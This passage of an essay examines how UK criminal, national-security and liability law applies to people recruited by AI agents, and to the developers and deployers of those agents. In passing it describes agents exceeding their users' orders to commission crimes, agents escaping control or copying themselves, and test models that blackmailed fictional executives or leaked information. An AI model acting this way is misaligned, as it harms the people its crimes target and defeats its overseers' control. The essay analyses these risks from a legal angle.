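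That leaves the designated bodies. The UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill*, which became the 2026 Act, defines a "body" to include "any association or combination of persons". According to the Home Office notes, the Home Secretary can't designate an individual. A single program is not a combination of persons, but one could argue that its helpers are.

Terrorism law uses the same phrase to define an organisation. Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, discusses a case about the Tamil Tigers in which the tribunal that hears challenges to bans on terrorist groups interpreted the phrase. It held that an organisation needs no hierarchy, but that its members must take steps towards a shared purpose and have some interaction with one another. Hall doubts that this settles the question, since it leaves unclear how an organisation differs from an online movement. A hundred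 people who run errands for the same agent but have never heard of one another would fail even this loose test. A group of enthusiasts who knowingly worked for the agent and discussed it among themselves might pass.

The Home Secretary would also have to believe that the group had been involved in "foreign power threat activity". This includes one offence that doesn't require a foreign power: entering or inspecting a prohibited place, such as a military site, for a purpose prejudicial to the United Kingdom. Enthusiasts who had done this for the agent might therefore qualify for designation, though a court could refuse to call it foreign power activity. The photographer could be guilty of the same offence if he had photographed an airbase, but a supermarket's warehouse isn't a prohibited place.

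Terrorism law can apply without a foreign power, but it requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. An agent that damages a warehouse to help its user's grocery business doesn't have one. The Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* quotes Hall as saying that "Only human beings can commit terrorism offences". A helper with such a cause of his own could still be guilty, but the photographer may only want the fee.

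The ordinary criminal law does better. If the agent hires a second man who knowingly sets fire to the warehouse, that man is an arsonist and the photographer is his accessory. The law is harder to apply if the second man was fooled as well. It would normally treat whoever fooled him as the offender, but here that is a piece of software, so the photographer has helped with a crime that nobody committed. Krook says that an accessory can be guilty even when the main offender can't be prosecuted, but the cases he cites involve human offenders. The Serious Crime Act probably covers this case, because prosecutors can rely on the helper's own guilty state of mind if the person who does the damage lacks one.

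The photographer knows that no state is involved, so he is not guilty under section 3. Someone who photographs the warehouse in the mistaken belief that the agent works for Russian intelligence could be guilty because he meant to help. Howard Phillips was guilty on that basis when he offered his services to undercover British officers.

A legislature could make it an offence to knowingly help prepare serious sabotage, whoever is behind it. This would be better than adding AI systems to the list of foreign powers, because courts wouldn't have to decide what sort of thing an AI system is or who it was working for. The offence would still not apply to unwitting helpers.

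### Three kinds of AI hirer

How much of this matters depends on whether anyone is using the agent. The table shows the legal position of a British helper who did something harmless in itself, such as taking a photograph, if the plan then went ahead.

| Who is behind the agent | Who else is guilty | A helper who knew everything | A helper who suspected nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state | The officers who used the agent | Guilty under the 2023 Act | Not guilty |
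| A criminal | The criminal | Guilty as an accessory | Not guilty |
| An ordinary user whose orders it exceeded | Possibly nobody | Probably guilty, but only under the ordinary law | Not guilty |
| Nobody who can be traced | Nobody the police can find | Probably guilty, but only under the ordinary law unless prosecutors can prove a link to a state | Not guilty |

An AI agent used by a state or a criminal is another cutout. The *National Security Act 2023* already covers indirect links to a foreign power, and its wording does not exclude links through software. Krook mentions Chinese hackers who used Anthropic's Claude model to attack thirty targets in 2025, a few of them successfully. Although the software did most of the work, the hackers are just as guilty and just as hard to arrest as if they had done it themselves.

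The Act is hard to apply when an agent exceeds its orders, even if a state is using the agent. Suppose a foreign service tells an agent to collect published information about a British company, and the agent hires somebody to steal documents from the company's office. The thief's act only has to form part of a course of conduct carried out for the foreign power. Prosecutors would say that the whole operation was for the service, and the defence would say that the service had asked only for published information. The Act doesn't clearly settle this. A state could exploit the uncertainty by keeping its written instructions innocent and relying on the agent to exceed them.

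When nobody can trace an agent's user, a hidden person may be controlling it, or it may be running after its user has lost interest. Krook quotes Zittrain, who compares such abandoned agents to satellites "lobbed into orbit and then forgotten". The police may be unable to tell whether anyone is still in control. If a state was behind the agent but prosecutors can't prove it, even a helper who knew of the state's role may escape the more serious offence, unless prosecutors can show that he meant to benefit a foreign power.

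The worker will often be the only human anyone can identify, and Krook worries that this will give the police a strong incentive to find a way to hold the worker responsible. The worker may also have the best evidence of what the user wanted. If the agent wrote to the worker that its user had asked for one thing but it had decided on another, that message could show the user's intent even if every other record is gone.

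### Agents built to follow the law

Lawmakers could try to change the agent instead of threatening the helper. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents and requiring developers to design agents that comply with them. Such an agent would serve its user loyally within the law but refuse to break it. The article calls agents that lack this restraint "AI henchmen".

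Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a handful of rules into code, which works badly for vague laws. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this translation is no longer necessary, because AI systems can already read laws in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability. Future agents could keep up with changes in the law and consult a lawyer about hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues are particularly concerned about AI agents in government, where legal immunities often protect officials from being held to account afterwards.

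This approach takes a tool away from the criminal user, who must then find a less scrupulous agent or do the hiring himself, but it doesn't deter anyone in the usual sense. It could also prevent the pyramid scheme, where a threat of punishment would have had little effect because no human intended a crime.

But an agent can refuse only what it can recognise as illegal. If a user gives it one fragment of a plan, the agent is much like a courier with a sealed parcel, and can become an unwitting helper. It can ask what the job is for, but the user can lie. The company that runs the agent may be better placed to recognise the plan, but only if the user brings it several of the fragments.

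Instructions to behave well don't always work either. The Law Commission describes tests of 16 advanced models in a simulated company, published before July 2025. Some models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked information, sometimes after being told not to. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agents won't follow the law by default, so they want legal compliance to be a design requirement.

Because the restraint is part of the agent, this remedy could keep working even when the agent is beyond its developer's control and nobody is supervising it. But if the agent escaped control because its training failed, its respect for the law may have failed too. Someone who downloads a model can also try to remove the restraint.

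### Judging what the software did

The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that, because AI programs don't have intentions as people do, courts should apply objective standards to what the software did. They think the people who design, deploy or use the software should answer for the results, and that a firm shouldn't get an easier legal standard by replacing an employee with a program.

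In the Law Commission's example of the letters to investors, this would avoid the question of what the company knew. A court would compare the letters with what a reasonable person in the same job would have written, and the company would be liable if the software fell short of that standard. The same approach would work for an agent that hires people. If a sensible manager would have seen that a job was likely to help a fraud, the firm that deployed the agent would be responsible for offering it, even if no employee had seen the advertisement.

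The threat of sanctions falls on users and firms, who decide how much freedom to give an agent and how closely to watch it. It would give them a reason to supervise the hiring, which a worker at the end of the chain cannot do. Like other rules that do not require proof of knowledge, this standard suits damages and fines much better than prison sentences.

The standard can still apply after an agent has got out of control, as long as someone can identify who released it. If the agent has no traceable user and runs on a model anyone can download, a victim may win the argument about the standard but have nobody to collect from.

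### Punishing the software

Krook quotes a proposal by Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor (2024) to penalise the AI system itself under "a new punitive regime, separate from criminal law", intended to deter AI agents. He doubts that this is feasible. If the authorities punish one instance of a model, the user can open a new chat and try again. If they punish the whole model, they penalise every instance, including those that did nothing wrong. An agent may also be able to copy itself elsewhere.

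Another difficulty involves S, which in the earlier formula for deterrence is how bad the penalty would be for whoever is deciding whether to take the job. People dislike prison without being trained to, but for an AI agent, S depends on how the developer trained it. A developer who can train an agent to give proper weight to a fine can presumably also train it to refuse the crime, and refusing doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to be caught.

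Money may be an exception, because an agent needs it for many of the tasks that people give it. Krook discusses a proposal to treat all of a user's agents as a single "A-corp", a sort of company that could sign contracts, spend money and pay fines. If an A-corp has £1,000 and can earn £500 from an illegal job, it will come out ahead when nobody catches it and lose everything when somebody does. In symbols, where p is the chance of being caught, the average gain in pounds is:

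500 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

This is positive until p reaches one in three. Raising the fine to £1 million makes no difference, because the A-corp has only £1,000 to lose and could move that money before the fine arrives. Requiring each A-corp to keep a large deposit with a regulator would be more effective, but only against agents whose users had registered them.

The Law Commission raises the possibility of giving AI systems legal personality but does not propose it. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the commission thinks this would require some way of imposing sanctions on a system that committed an offence. It could also have a strange side effect on collaborator law, because two AI systems working together might then be a "combination of persons", and so a body that the Home Secretary could designate if the other conditions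 were met. A helper could then commit the offence of assisting them, but only if he knew, or should have known, what he was helping.

Fines and bans would do little against an agent that has escaped its developer's control. The authorities could act against it only if they could freeze its money or cut off its access to computers, and by then they would be more interested in stopping it than in punishing it.

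### Making developers and deployers pay

A developer usually has assets and an address, but it is rarely the only firm involved. The Law Commission describes supply chains in which different companies collect the data, train the model, adapt it for a particular job and build the finished product, sometimes in different countries. It may be unclear which of them owed a duty to the victim. Courts have dealt with similar problems before. In 1932, the House of Lords held that a manufacturer could owe a duty to a woman who found a snail in her ginger beer, although she hadn't bought it from him.

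Krook lists several defences that a developer might try under existing law. The developer can say that a user jailbroke the model, meaning he bypassed its safeguards, and that the resulting crime was the user's doing. English law is also reluctant to punish people for failing to act. In a negligence claim, a firm may be safe if it followed a practice that responsible experts in the industry accept, as long as it stands up to logical scrutiny.

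He suggests borrowing an Australian approach called "systems intentionality", in which a court infers a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. A developer that released agents without testing whether they would recruit people for crimes might then count as reckless, even if no single employee understood the risk.

For the largest risks, Krook would go further and make developers strictly liable, as chemical manufacturers can be for pollution. As with banks, the prospect of a fine could lead a firm that releases a million agents to test them more carefully, even though it can't know which few will misbehave.

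Liability for developers is useful against escaped agents because a firm that expects to pay for an escape has a reason to guard against one before release, even if it could do nothing about the agent afterwards. The threat of liability is weak if the damage would far exceed what the firm could pay, or if the developer is in a country that won't enforce the judgment. It may also fail if someone else has modified a downloadable model, since the original developer can say that the dangerous version wasn't its product.

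Holding deployers liable requires finding them, and agent identifiers could help with that. An agent without an identifier may still need an account on a gig platform and a way to pay its workers. If regulators can fine the firms that provide these services, the firms have a reason to turn away agents without identifiers, even when nobody can find the user or prove what the worker knew.
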